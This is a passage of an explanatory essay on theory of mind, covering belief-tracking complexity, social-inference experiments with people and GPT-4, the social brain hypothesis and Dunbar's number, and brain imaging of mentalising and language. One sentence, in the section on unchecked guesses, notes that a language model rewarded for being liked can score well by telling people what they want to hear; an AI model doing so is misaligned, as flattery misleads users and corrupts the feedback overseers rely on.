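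*Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) uses dynamic epistemic logic, a branch of logic for tracking how events change what people know and believe. It represents a person's beliefs as the set of situations, or "worlds", that the person considers possible. When something happens, the model pairs each world with every event that could have taken place in it. In the marble story, an observer needs one world in which Anne moved the marble and another, matching Sally's belief, in which she didn't. Each further event that somebody misses can double the number of worlds, so twenty such events could produce about a million.

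In the problem they studied, a computer is given an initial situation, a series of events and a statement about someone's beliefs, and must decide whether the statement is true at the end. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, though the time may grow much faster.

Every problem in PSPACE is also in EXPTIME, so by this measure generalised chess is at least as hard as tracking beliefs. Chess has been proved to need exponential time. Most computer scientists expect that the belief problem does too, but nobody has proved it. A limited version of the chess question falls in the same class as the belief problem. According to *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022), Storer proved in 1983 that it is PSPACE-complete to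 decide whether White can force mate within a given number of moves, if that number doesn't grow too fast with the size of the board.

But the ranking is weak evidence in either direction. The theorems are about perfect answers to the worst cases as problems grow larger, while Deep Blue beat Kasparov on an ordinary board without playing perfectly. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980), who proved a hardness result for Go, acknowledged that it had no a priori relevance to finding the best strategy from an empty board. The same caution applies to inverse planning. Baker and colleagues (2017) note that perfect planning under uncertainty is intractable in general, but that good approximations exist in some cases and modern software can handle problems with millions of states.

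The two theorems also concern different tasks. The belief problem includes a complete list of what happened and who could see it, and it does not require working out what anyone wants. It therefore leaves out much of what makes people hard to understand.

Finally, a theorem about computation applies to brains as well as computers. Van de Pol and colleagues studied a resulting paradox: people seem to use theory of mind every day, while formal models imply that they shouldn't be able to. They suggest that people solve only a restricted version of the problem, in which some feature *k* stays small. If the time needed grows like 2^k multiplied by something moderate, then *k* = 3 multiplies the time by eight and *k* = 30 by about a billion. Most of the combinations of features they examined left the belief problem intractable even when restricted in this way, but one made it manageable. If such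 a restriction explains how people cope, a machine that deals with the same everyday situations can benefit from it too.

### People who know that someone is watching

A person who knows that someone is trying to read them may behave differently, whereas a storm doesn't change direction because of a weather forecast. Suppose the student knows that a Lebanese colleague is watching and wants to please him. The observer now thinks there is an even chance that she is acting to please him, in which case she walks on with probability 0.8 whatever she wants or believes. In the three cases where the chance of walking on was 0.1, it rises to 0.45, halfway between 0.1 and 0.8. The probability that she prefers Lebanese food and believes the truck is there drops from 73 percent to 0.8/2.15, or about 37 percent.

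Programs can put on such shows too. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes one that chooses a character's movements by predicting what an observer would infer from them. When a robot was meant to look helpful or obstructive, viewers understood the program's animations significantly better than those made by ordinary planning, but there was no difference when the robot was meant to look indifferent. The method also made a cartoon figure mime dragging a heavy box uphill when the box was light.

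In an extreme case, someone resolves to do the opposite of whatever a machine predicts, so no prediction it announces can be right, however powerful it is. The same person could also defeat a human forecaster, but could not defeat a prediction kept secret from them. The limit is therefore on announcing predictions, and it gives no reason to think that machines are worse than people at making them.

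Most social situations lack the guarantee that minimax gives in chess, but people often want others to understand them. They point, explain themselves and exaggerate, which makes their minds easier to infer.

*Evaluating and Modeling Social Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, tested 75 people and several of OpenAI's GPT models. One task was a version of the food-truck problem, in which they had to infer someone's preferences from the route that person took. Without a worked example, GPT-4 named the favourite truck correctly 72 percent of the time, close to the 75 percent scored by people who did the task in text form. It was much worse at giving the complete order of preference, which it got right 21 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people. After one worked example, GPT-4 did better than people at naming the favourite (91 percent against 84) but still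 did worse on the complete order (41 percent against 64).

In the other task, someone who prefers one of two destinations must choose a route that quickly reveals this preference to an observer. Stepping away from the unwanted destination early may be a good choice, even if it makes the walk longer. Most people chose a route that signalled their preference, while GPT-4 mostly went straight to its destination. *Evaluating and Modeling Social Intelligence* concludes that people reached at least order two in their reasoning, while the GPT models reasoned only at order zero, which in its numbering means planning without considering what the observer will infer.

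GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results don't measure what machines can do in 2026. They do show that a system can be about as good as people at guessing a favourite but much worse at inferring everything else that the same walk reveals. Even the people got the complete order wrong more than half the time before the worked example.

### Guesses that nobody checks

A chess program gets the result of every game it plays. Someone who decides that a colleague has gone quiet because he is offended may never learn whether she was right, and he may be too polite to say if she asks. If learning depends on correction, this lack of feedback looks like a serious obstacle to learning about minds, for people as well as machines.

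The obstacle is smaller than it looks, because guesses about minds lead to predictions about behaviour, which we can observe. We can see whether the student stops at the Lebanese truck or turns back. In conversation, the next sentence often reveals a misunderstanding. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a wrong guess can go uncorrected indefinitely if it never leads to a wrong prediction, but such a guess does no harm when the goal is prediction.

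A more persistent problem is that this feedback is slow and hard to interpret. A chess program can play itself millions of times under identical rules, but nobody can rerun a conversation with a colleague to see how they would have responded to a different remark. When a prediction fails, the observer may also not know whether they misjudged the other person's desire or belief, or were just unlucky.

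Reinforcement learning is a practical test of the feedback argument because it can't work without a score. If developers can construct scores that produce real social skill, the missing verdict is an engineering problem. One approach is to build a simulated world in which agents are more likely to succeed if they understand others. Cuzzolin's (2026) survey, *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, describes one such environment, called symmetric machine theory of mind. Nobody has to check what the agents believe about each other to score them. However, the agents learn about other agents, and as the Hanabi programs showed, what a program learns from partners like itself may be useless with people.

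Cuzzolin also mentions a method in which agents learn to infer goals and beliefs from records of their own behaviour. This is clever because the agent's inferences can be checked against the goals behind its own actions. The method should work well to the extent that other minds resemble the agent's, but an agent that has never been embarrassed has no records of its own from which to learn to recognise embarrassment.

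Developers can also write puzzles with known answers and reward a model for getting them right, but the model may learn patterns specific to those puzzles instead of the general skill. Wang and colleagues checked for this by training a system on their food-truck task. When its training covered all three kinds of route, it got about 97 percent of the answers right. When they left out the routes that ended at the last truck, its accuracy on those routes fell to zero. Despite plenty of feedback, it had apparently not learned to infer what the person wanted.

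The rewards in a language model's second stage of training are more like everyday social feedback than the rewards for solving any puzzle, but they measure whether someone liked a reply. A model can therefore score well by correctly inferring what a person thinks or wants, or by telling them what almost anyone would like to hear.

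## Do larger brains go with richer social lives?

Brains use a lot of energy. The human brain takes about 20 percent of the energy an adult uses at rest, and up to 66 percent in childhood, according to *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022). An organ that uses this much energy should benefit the animal in some way. According to the social brain hypothesis, the main benefit for primates is the ability to live with one another, so species with more demanding social lives should have larger brains.

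### An easy life in the forest

Nicholas Humphrey arrived at the idea by noticing how little apes seem to need their intelligence. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) recalls two months spent watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains. Food was plentiful, predators were rare, and the gorillas did little but eat, sleep and play. Yet laboratory experiments had shown that apes can solve new problems by reasoning. Evolution tends to reduce abilities that animals don't use, so Humphrey wanted to know what apes used their reasoning for.

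Humphrey concluded that survival in the forest, even when it involves tools, depends mostly on knowledge, which animals can pick up from one another without inventing anything. For example, chimpanzees fish for termites with thin probes. When the primatologist Teleki tried this, he could not work out in advance which probe to choose, where to insert it or how to twiddle it. He had to learn by trial and error and by copying an experienced chimpanzee called Leakey.

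Humphrey found his answer in a laboratory at Madingley, near Cambridge, where a colleague's monkeys lived in groups of eight or nine. Their cages were almost bare, and he had worried that this would stunt their minds. Then he noticed an infant pestering its mother, two adolescents play-fighting, and a female trying to get close to an old male who was grooming another monkey, and he saw that the monkeys had each other to think about. To do well in a group, an animal has to predict what the others will do from evidence that Humphrey called "ephemeral, ambiguous and liable to change", partly because the animal's own actions change it. If the cleverest animals have the most offspring, each generation faces cleverer rivals than the last, so the pressure to be clever keeps rising.

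He compared this to chess, because a social animal also plans along a tree of possible moves and replies. But he recognized that the comparison fails because social animals partly adopt one another's goals, which he called sympathy, whereas chess players only want to win. Most of the difficulties he describes also come from features that chess lacks. He likens social life to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls and hoops are alive and keep moving.

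In a postscript, Humphrey proposed testing the idea by comparing species, and predicted that those with more complex societies would have more intelligent individuals. Wolves seemed to be an exception because they had complex societies but no great intellect, while orangutans seemed intelligent despite their simple societies. But researchers had no agreed way to measure social complexity or intelligence, so they could easily explain away any species that didn't fit.

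### Dunbar's number

Robin Dunbar, a British anthropologist and psychologist, measured social complexity by the average size of a species' groups and intelligence by the neocortex ratio. This ratio is the volume of the neocortex (the outer layer that makes up most of a primate's brain) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), he found that the ratio correlated with group size but not with ecological measures. He suggested that an animal has to keep track of its relationships, and that the neocortex limits how many it can manage.

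The data covered 36 genera, which are groups of closely related species. In *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, Dunbar (1993) gives the line that fits them best. If *N* is the average group size and *C* the neocortex ratio, then

log *N* = 0.093 + 3.389 × log *C*

and differences in the ratio account for 76 percent of the variation in group size, measured on this logarithmic scale. A genus with a ratio of 2 should live in groups of about 13. Doubling the ratio multiplies the expected group size by 2^3.389, or roughly ten.

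Dunbar then applied the formula to humans. The human neocortex takes up 1,006.5 of the brain's 1,251.8 cubic centimetres, so its ratio to the remaining 245.3 is 4.1. For that ratio, the formula predicts a group size of 148, which popular writers round to 150 and call Dunbar's number. No other primate has a ratio within a third of ours, so the prediction extrapolates far beyond the data. Dunbar acknowledged that statisticians frown on such extrapolation and described the exercise as exploratory. He gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 100 to 231, and other measures of brain size produced estimates between 108 and 249.

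Dunbar looked for groups of this size among hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers. These societies had overnight camps averaging 38 people, tribes averaging 1,155, and clans or villages in between. In the nine societies with accurate counts, the middle level averaged 148 people, almost exactly as predicted. The match is less impressive than it looks, because Dunbar did not specify in advance which level the formula applied to and instead checked whether any level had the right size. A middle level has to fall between camps and tribes, and the geometric mean of their average sizes is about 209, which is also inside his interval.

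*Structure and function in human and primate social networks* (2020) lists more recent estimates of the size of personal networks, based on Christmas card lists, phone records, wedding invitations and Facebook friends. They range from 78 to 250 and average about 154. However, people may have different relationships with those they send cards to and those they phone, so these sources may not all measure the same limit.

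### Why related species are not independent evidence

Species that share an ancestor may not count as separate evidence that larger brains go with larger groups. Suppose a researcher measures five species of lemur, all with small brains and small groups, and five species of macaque, all with larger brains and larger groups. On a graph, the ten points suggest a strong relationship. But the macaques may have inherited both features from one ancestor, in which case large brains and large groups appeared together only once, and that could easily be a coincidence.

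Biologists correct for this with an evolutionary tree. A common method, phylogenetic generalised least squares, fits an equation such as

log(brain) = *a* + *b* × log(body) + *c* × log(group) + error

to all the species at once. Ordinary regression assumes that the errors for different species have nothing to do with each other. The phylogenetic version sets the correlation between two species' errors at λ times the fraction of the tree's history that their ancestors shared.

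Grabowski and colleagues used a tree that goes back 73 million years. Two macaques that separated 3 million years ago share 70/73 of that history, so if λ is 1, their errors have a correlation of 0.96. Large brains in all five macaques are then little more evidence than a large brain in one. Small differences among the five still add evidence, because they arose separately. A macaque and a lemur whose ancestors split at the root of the tree have uncorrelated errors. If λ is 0, the method becomes ordinary regression. Researchers usually estimate λ from the data.

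### Fruit, territory and mating systems

Alex DeCasien began her doctorate convinced by Dunbar's graphs. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, she describes finding two studies that disagreed about which primates have the largest brains relative to body size. One found that monogamous species do, and the other found that species in which several males and several females live together do. Both studies presented their result as support for the social brain hypothesis.

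*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) compared 144 primate species, more than three times as many as earlier studies had used, according to Lab Manager's *Why Are Primates Big-Brained?* After correcting for body size and evolutionary history, the study found that fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters. Group size, social system and mating system did not predict brain size. Eating fruit may select for intelligence, since fruit ripens in scattered places at different times and often has a tough skin. Fruit also contains more energy than leaves, so fruit-eaters may just have enough energy to support a bigger brain.

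Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, ran the same phylogenetic analysis on two datasets of about a hundred species each. They estimated λ at close to 1 in every case. Body size alone explained 77 percent of the variation in brain size in the first dataset and 73 percent in the second. Adding group size, home range, diet, activity by day or night, and life in trees or on the ground raised these figures only to 80 and 75 percent, which leaves a few percentage points for all the social and ecological theories to explain.

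Home range, the area over which an animal travels, appeared in all seven of the models that fitted the full datasets well, while group size appeared in two. But the results were unstable. Even when Powell and colleagues restricted both datasets to the same species and used the same brain measurements, diet was significant in one and home range in the other. Part of the problem is that the analysis needs one group size for each species, but group size in a single population of yellow baboons ranges from 8 to 44, and estimates across baboon populations vary about twentyfold.

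They also reproduced Dunbar's result when they kept only the species in a 1981 collection of brain measurements that he and many others have relied on. The best model in both datasets then included group size. The choice of species seems to matter more here than the choice between neocortex and whole brain.

The evidence that diet explains brain size is also uncertain. In *Whatever you want*, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) report that the link between fruit and brain size was no longer statistically significant when they used a newer, larger dataset. In one set of tests, they varied which other factors they included, and the p-value for the number of males in a group (the probability of so strong a link arising by chance) ranged from 0.039 to 0.78, while the number of females stayed significant throughout. In *Why big brains?* (2021), all of the best models for primates include diet,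 but two social measures also get some support.

Grabowski and colleagues object to the usual phylogenetic method because it implies that a species immediately acquires the right brain size for its way of life. A lineage that recently switched from fruit to leaves may still have a fruit-eater's brain. In their model, brain size evolves towards an optimum for each combination of diet and mating system, at a speed estimated from the data. When they fitted the model to 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that remained after accounting for body size.

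In this model, mating system had a large effect on brain size. In some non-leaf-eating species, females live apart and one male's range overlaps with those of several females. A lineage that lived in mixed groups of several males and females for the full 73 million years would have a brain about three times larger for its body than one that had lived in this scattered way. Switching from a varied diet to leaves in a mixed group would shrink the brain by almost half over the same period, though the standard error is nearly as large as the estimate.

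Group size, which Dunbar had used from the start, had a slightly negative effect. Doubling it would shrink the brain by 2.7 percent over 73 million years. Grabowski and colleagues trace this to lemurs and their relatives. They note that the effect is what remains after the model accounts for mating system, so it doesn't mean that living with others shrinks the brain. But it does make group size look like a poor measure of social complexity, since a herd animal can have hundreds of neighbours and no relationship with most of them.

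### How uncertain is 150?

*‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, by Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), repeats the extrapolation to people with newer data and phylogenetic methods. It uses both Bayesian and least-squares approaches, and several measures of the brain.

| Method | Brain measure | Species | Estimated human group | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Neocortex and rest of brain, entered separately | 71 | 69 | 4–292 |
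| Bayesian | Neocortex ratio | 71 | 109 | 5–520 |
| Bayesian | Brain weight and body weight | 142 | 80 | 4–330 |
| Least squares | Neocortex and rest of brain, entered separately | 71 | 16 | 2–128 |
| Least squares | Neocortex ratio | 71 | 42 | 5–336 |
| Least squares | Brain weight and body weight | 142 | 24 | 3–176 |

Lindenfors and colleagues consider the first row the best test of Dunbar's idea. It is consistent with people living in nuclear families or in villages of nearly 300. Like Dunbar's number, these estimates are for an average group, but the popular version of his number treats it as a maximum. The Swedish tax authority, for example, reorganised its offices to keep them below 150 people. Lindenfors and colleagues remark that this limit seems to leave out the employees' friends and family.

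Brain size and group size can still be related in primates despite such wide intervals, because a real relationship may be nearly useless for predicting a single unusual species. But the intervals mean that data on other primates' brains give very little support to the number 150. Whatever support it has must come from counting human groups, and several researchers who have done so got quite different numbers.

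### Which line to draw

Dunbar replied on Social Science Space, a website about social research, that the Stockholm group had made an elementary mistake by choosing the wrong kind of regression. Ordinary regression assumes that all the scatter is in the quantity on the vertical axis. Brain measurements also contain errors, which make the fitted line too flat. Dunbar prefers reduced major axis regression, which allows for scatter in both directions and gives a steeper line.

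The ordinary slope is the correlation *r* times the standard deviation of group size divided by that of the brain measure. The reduced major axis slope leaves out the *r*, so it is steeper by a factor of 1/*r*. In *What Relative Neocortex Size Tells Us About Social Evolution*, Dunbar uses the reduced major axis method on 45 data points. The correlation between group size and relative neocortex size is 0.309, so his preferred line is about 3.2 times as steep as the ordinary one.

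Dunbar has a reasonable case for using the steeper line to describe how two noisy measurements scale with each other. But the ordinary line gives smaller squared errors on average when predicting one from the other, and Dunbar got his figure of 150 by predicting human group size from the human brain. The steeper line also cannot show that the relationship exists, because its slope would be just as steep if the correlation were close to zero. Dunbar reports that the explained variation rises from 9.6 percent to 74.9 percent when he changes the line. But changing the line doesn't change how closely brain size and group size are correlated in the same data, so the second percentage must be measuring something else.

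He also leaves out the correction for shared ancestry. His reasons are that social and ecological traits in primates show hardly any tendency to be similar in related species, that about 30 tests gave the same outcome with and without the correction, and that the correction reduces statistical power. His argument is hard to reconcile with the results of Powell and colleagues. The regression needs the correction if related species have similar errors, and a λ near 1 indicates that they do.

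Dunbar's last reason is that the data don't form a single line. He divides primates into four "grades", with average groups of about 35, 17, 9 and 3 animals, and argues that each step up required new social skills and a larger neocortex. A correction that looks for one overall trend could hide such steps. But the argument is partly circular, because he sorted species into grades by how far their groups were above or below the size expected for their neocortex. It isn't surprising that the grades then differed in group size.

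*Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviews 44 published analyses and finds that social measures tend to go with the absolute size of the brain or neocortex, while diet tends to go with brain size relative to the body. If this pattern holds, some of the studies disagree because they measured different things. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) gives diet a larger role than he did in 1992. He now links large brains to living in large groups as a defence against predators, and argues that brains could grow much larger only in species that switched to eating more fruit.

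That account may be right, but the same data would also fit if fruit-eating came first and clever fruit-eaters later became able to manage larger groups. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, concede that virtually all the studies in this field rest on correlations. They hope to identify causes with path analysis, which arranges correlations along a proposed chain of causes. Powell and colleagues reply that path analysis can't determine which way causation runs and depends on the same unstable data.

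González-Forero and Gardner (2018) approached the problem differently in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, by modelling how an individual divides its energy between growing a brain, growing a body and reproducing. The brain makes up for the energy it uses by producing skills for obtaining food, either alone against nature, with help, or in competition with others. They then varied the mix of these challenges and calculated which brain and body sizes would evolve.

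Their model produced brains and bodies of human size when 60 percent of the challenges were ecological, 30 percent were cooperative and 10 percent were competition between groups. Competition between individuals, which drove the ratchet in Humphrey's account, made no useful contribution. Cooperation in the model tended to make brains smaller, since individuals could rely on their partners' skills. The model does deal with causes, but only those built into it. For example, it assumes particular ways in which skill turns into food, which nobody can measure in early humans.

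### Monkeys and people with more companions

Species differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate any one difference. Dunbar increasingly relies on comparisons between individuals of the same species, which have much more in common. *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health*, a 2025 review, reports that people and monkeys with larger social networks have larger brain regions for managing relationships.

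The best evidence on whether social life affects the brain or the reverse comes from captive macaques. In *Social network size affects neural circuits in macaques*, Sallet and colleagues (2011) scanned 23 monkeys that lived alone or in groups of up to seven. Those in larger groups had more grey matter in parts of the temporal and prefrontal cortex. Because people had decided which monkeys lived together, bigger brains are unlikely to have led the monkeys to seek more company, and living with others probably changed their brains.

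Captive monkeys live in unusual conditions, so a study of free-ranging macaques is a useful check. In *Social connections predict brain structure in a multidimensional free-ranging primate society*, Testard and colleagues (2022) examined monkeys on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico. Adults with more grooming partners had a larger region in the middle of the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove on the side of the brain, and a larger part of the insula. The size of these regions did not vary with social rank. Infants' brains did not vary with how well connected their mothers were, which fits better with a difference that develops as a monkey grows up than with one that is simply inherited.

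These results are good evidence that social experience and brain structure are connected, but weaker evidence for the social brain hypothesis, which concerns changes over millions of years. If a macaque's brain grows because it has more companions, brain size is partly a result of group life, whereas Dunbar treats it as a limit on group life. We also can't infer from growth with practice how difficult the practised skill is compared with others.

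Human studies are harder to interpret because people choose their friends. Bickart and colleagues (2011) reported in *Amygdala volume and social network size in humans* that, among 58 adults, those with larger and more complex social networks tended to have a larger amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain involved in emotion. For *Orbital prefrontal cortex volume predicts social network size*, Joanne Powell and colleagues (2012) scanned the brains of 40 people and tested how many nested mental states they could follow in a story. People with a larger volume in the lower front part of the brain tended to do better on the test, and those who did better tended to have more friends.

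The second study comes closest to the mechanism in the hypothesis, because it links brain volume to friends through the ability to model minds. But a lively social life may also train someone to follow complicated stories about who knows what, and a single scan of each person can't separate the two explanations.

Small samples create another problem. With 58 people, any correlation stronger than about 0.26 counts as significant, and a researcher who tests several brain regions has several chances of finding one by luck. In *No strong evidence that social network index is associated with gray matter volume*, Lin and colleagues (2020) noted that different studies had found the link in different regions. They registered their plan in advance, scanned 92 adults and examined every region of the cortex and the structures beneath it. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no region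 that predicted the size of people's social networks.

This study was larger and more careful than those it questioned, but 92 people are still few for such a wide search. If a researcher tests a hundred regions and applies the standard correction, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to count as significant, so the study could have missed a modest link with the amygdala or prefrontal cortex. The small studies probably overstate the relationship in humans, and its size is still unknown.

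### Toddlers and apes

Humphrey had asked for a laboratory test of social skill, which he expected would also measure high-level intelligence. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) came close to running one in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger or choosing a suitable tool. Others were social, such as copying a solution, using someone's pointing to find a reward or working out what a person was trying to do.

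Children and chimpanzees both got about 68 percent of the physical tasks right, and orangutans got about 59 percent. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74 percent and the apes between 33 and 36 percent. Toddlers already have much larger brains than chimpanzees, but on this test they outperformed them only on the social tasks. This contradicts Humphrey's expectation that one test would measure both physical and social intelligence.

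Herrmann and colleagues argue that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, which later allow children to overtake apes at everything else. Brain size alone would not have predicted this pattern. But the comparison favours children in one respect, because the experimenters were human. The apes had to read another species' gestures, while the children had spent two and a half years with people pointing things out to them. The social tasks also didn't test whether participants understood false beliefs, so the study is more about learning from people and following their intentions than about modelling everything they think.

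### What brain size can measure

*The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On* describes the brain as a "computer" that has to be bigger because primates live in more complex societies. But brain size alone doesn't show how much social computation a brain does, because the brain also sees, smells, moves the body and remembers where the fruit is, and changes in these functions can have opposite effects on its size. Powell and colleagues point out that species active by day tend to have relatively large visual regions and small regions for smell. A switch from night to day activity can therefore reorganise much of the brain while hardly changing its total size.

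Studies of separate brain regions partly address this problem, especially studies of the regions people use when thinking about others' thoughts, but they don't always favour social explanations. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* (2024) mentions an earlier study of 29 scans from five species, in which the distance an animal travels each day had about ten times as much weight as group size in explaining whole-brain size. Five species are too few to settle the question, but studies of separate regions also leave it unclear whether foraging or social life matters more.

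Brain size also depends on how much energy an animal has available. A leaf-eater needs a large gut, which leaves less energy for a brain, however complicated its social life may be. Natural selection favours a larger brain when it leads to enough extra offspring to make up for the extra food it needs. A large brain may therefore mean that an animal faces a hard problem, that solving the problem brings a large benefit, or that energy-rich food such as fruit is plentiful.

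The evidence supports a weaker form of the social brain hypothesis than the one that became famous. Primates that live in mixed groups seem to have evolved larger brains than those that live scattered, and living with others probably affects the brains of individual macaques. Group life is a plausible reason for some of the growth in primate brains, alongside diet and foraging. But the data don't show that it was the main reason, or how much of the human brain is due to social life.

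## What does the brain evidence imply for machines?

Brain size reflects everything a brain does, including social skill. Brain scans give more specific evidence because they show which regions become more active when someone thinks about another person's thoughts. Some regions respond so selectively that people seem to have separate mechanisms for understanding minds. These scans don't directly show that a machine would need separate mechanisms too, or that building them would be hard.

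### A region that responds to thoughts

Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, scanned 25 adults while they read short stories. In one story, a boy tears newspaper into strips for an art project, and his mother throws them away while he is out. In another, someone leaves a pot of water on a low heat overnight, and by morning the water is gone. Readers have to infer a missing cause in both stories, but only the mother's action depends on a belief, that the strips were rubbish. Both kinds of story took about six and a half seconds to read. In 22 of the 25 people, a region near the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, responded more strongly to the stories about beliefs.

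These stories also differed from the others in including people and a false picture of the world, so a second experiment controlled for both. In one story, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple down while the film is developing. Like Sally's belief about her marble, the photograph shows something that is no longer true, but understanding it doesn't require thinking about a mind. People took slightly longer to answer questions about photographs than about beliefs, yet the region responded much more to the stories about beliefs. It also responded to stories about what people wanted. When a story only described someone's appearance, such as how tall Emily was, the response was no greater than to a description of the solar system.

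*Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) item analysis of empathy* later reported the same pattern in larger samples of 178 and 130 people, who answered questions about mental states and about facts. The regions that were more active for questions about mental states included the temporoparietal junction on both sides, parts of the temporal lobes, and areas along the midline at the front and back of the brain. Researchers call these regions the mentalising network.

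The temporoparietal junction also seems to help redirect attention to unexpected events, so it may respond to stories about mistaken people simply because they are surprising. One comparison found that redirecting attention and thinking about other minds used the same region. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009) repeated the comparison with finer scans in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind* and concluded that the two used neighbouring regions.

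A scan can show that a region is active during a task, but brain damage is a better test of whether the person needs that region. *Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage* (Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues, 2016) describes two patients with damage almost entirely confined to the left temporoparietal junction. Neither took another person's belief into account unless the researchers explicitly asked what that person thought or would do. But another patient, whose stroke destroyed much of the midline frontal part of the network, showed no significant impairment on theory-of-mind tasks. Some regions in the network may therefore respond to mental states without being necessary for understanding them.

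### Minds without grammar

*The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) reviews evidence that the mentalising network is not part of the brain's language system, even though people usually talk about thoughts in words. The language network, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds at least twice as strongly to language as to anything else researchers have compared it with, including music, arithmetic and reasoning about mental states.

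In *No evidence of theory of mind reasoning in the human language network*, Shain, Paunov and colleagues (2022) found an apparent exception among 151 people, whose language regions responded more to stories about false beliefs than to the comparison stories. But the two sets of stories also differed in wording, which accounted for 84 percent of the effect, according to a poster by Shain et al. (2023). The effect disappeared in a task without words.

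The language and Theory of Mind networks are still closely connected. Paunov, Blank and Fedorenko (2019) found in *Functionally distinct language and Theory of Mind networks are synchronized at rest* that the networks' activity rises and falls together, at rest and when people listen to language. *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (2025), a letter replying to the 2024 review, rejects the idea of a single segregated language network.

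Some people with aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, provide evidence that doesn't depend on scans. *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning* (2006) describes a patient called PH, who had severe problems with grammar, including with sentences of the form "Mary believes that it is raining". PH was still almost perfect on first-order false-belief tasks and on a second-order task that used no words. Researchers had already reported two patients who kept first-order theory of mind after losing most of their grammar.

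These cases are less extreme than the phrase "severe aphasia" suggests. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* points out that such patients had mainly lost grammar and could still understand many single words, so they may have kept some inner speech. Willems (2011), in *Communicating without a functioning language system*, cites an experiment in which healthy people did worse on a false-belief task while repeating speech aloud, although repeating speech takes attention as well as language.

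In *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* (2025), Peristeri, Durrleman and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict the earlier cases. They showed silent videos to 14 people with a degenerative disease that impairs grammar, and asked whether each ending fitted the story. When the answer depended on someone's false belief, the patients got 54 percent right, close to chance, while healthy people got 88 percent. When the answer depended on a physical cause, both groups scored between 86 and 88 percent. The patients who were worst at repeating sentences like "The nurses said that the flight is delayed" also tended to be worst at judging beliefs.

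However, these patients also had poor working memory and attention, which accounted for about three quarters of the link with grammar in the study's own analysis. A disease can damage two abilities at once even if neither depends on the other. One patient who has lost grammar but still understands false beliefs is therefore better evidence about whether adults need grammar to understand them than 14 patients who have trouble with both.

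Learning to understand beliefs may still require language. The study of PH suggests that grammar and theory of mind are connected only during development, with children using language to acquire a skill they can later use without it. Neuroscience News' *Language and Empathy Have Distinct Origins in the Developing Brain* describes scans in which children as young as three already used separate regions for language and for thinking about minds. But the network for thinking about minds still changes with age. Saxe et al. (2009) found that in younger children the right temporoparietal junction responds equally to physical and mental facts about people, while in older children it responds only to mental facts.

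### Autism and misunderstanding on both sides

Autism seems to provide the opposite case, because many autistic people have trouble with social reasoning although their basic language is intact. In the classic 1985 study with Sally and Anne, 16 of 20 autistic children failed to say that Sally would look for the marble where she had left it. Of 14 children with Down's syndrome, 12 answered correctly, although their general ability was lower. If language and social reasoning can each fail without the other, they probably depend on different systems.

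But four of the autistic children passed, and many autistic adults pass such tests easily. Autism also affects reactions to noise, attention to detail and the need for routine, which a fault in a purely social faculty would not explain. Deaf children whose parents don't sign fluently often pass false-belief tests late as well. They have no damaged faculty, but they have had fewer conversations about what people think.

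In 2012, Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, raised a different objection, which he called the "double empathy problem". When an autistic person and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, each has failed to read the other, yet researchers usually record a deficit only in the autistic person. Milton argued that the difficulty comes from a mismatch between people who experience the world differently.

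Milton's account doesn't explain why a child gets the marble story wrong, since the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's social style. It better explains why non-autistic people and an autistic adult who passes the tests may still find each other confusing. Autism is therefore weaker evidence for a separate faculty than it first appears. If Milton is right, understanding someone also depends on how similar that person is to oneself, which would put machines at a disadvantage.

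### Would a machine have the same division?

If language and mentalising are separate in adult brains, a sceptic could argue that language models practise only language, so we can't infer from their fluency whether they can model minds. The sceptic could cite *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024), which makes a general case for separating language from thought.

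Fluency alone is poor evidence of mentalising, and the case of PH, who could mentalise without fluent language, also shows that the two are separable. But the sceptic's argument uses "language" in two senses. The brain's language network processes words and sentences. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, it responds as strongly to a list of unrelated sentences as to a connected passage, so people must use other networks to follow the story. A language model is trained to predict the connected passage, including what Sally does when she comes back. Its training therefore covers work that the human brain divides among several networks.

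Whether a trained model also divides this work among separate parts does not show how well it does the work. A model might use the same parts for grammar and for reasoning about beliefs and do both well, or have a separate part for beliefs that works badly. The division in human brains may owe a lot to how brains grow and to the resources needed for long connections between cells, and neither applies in the same way to software.

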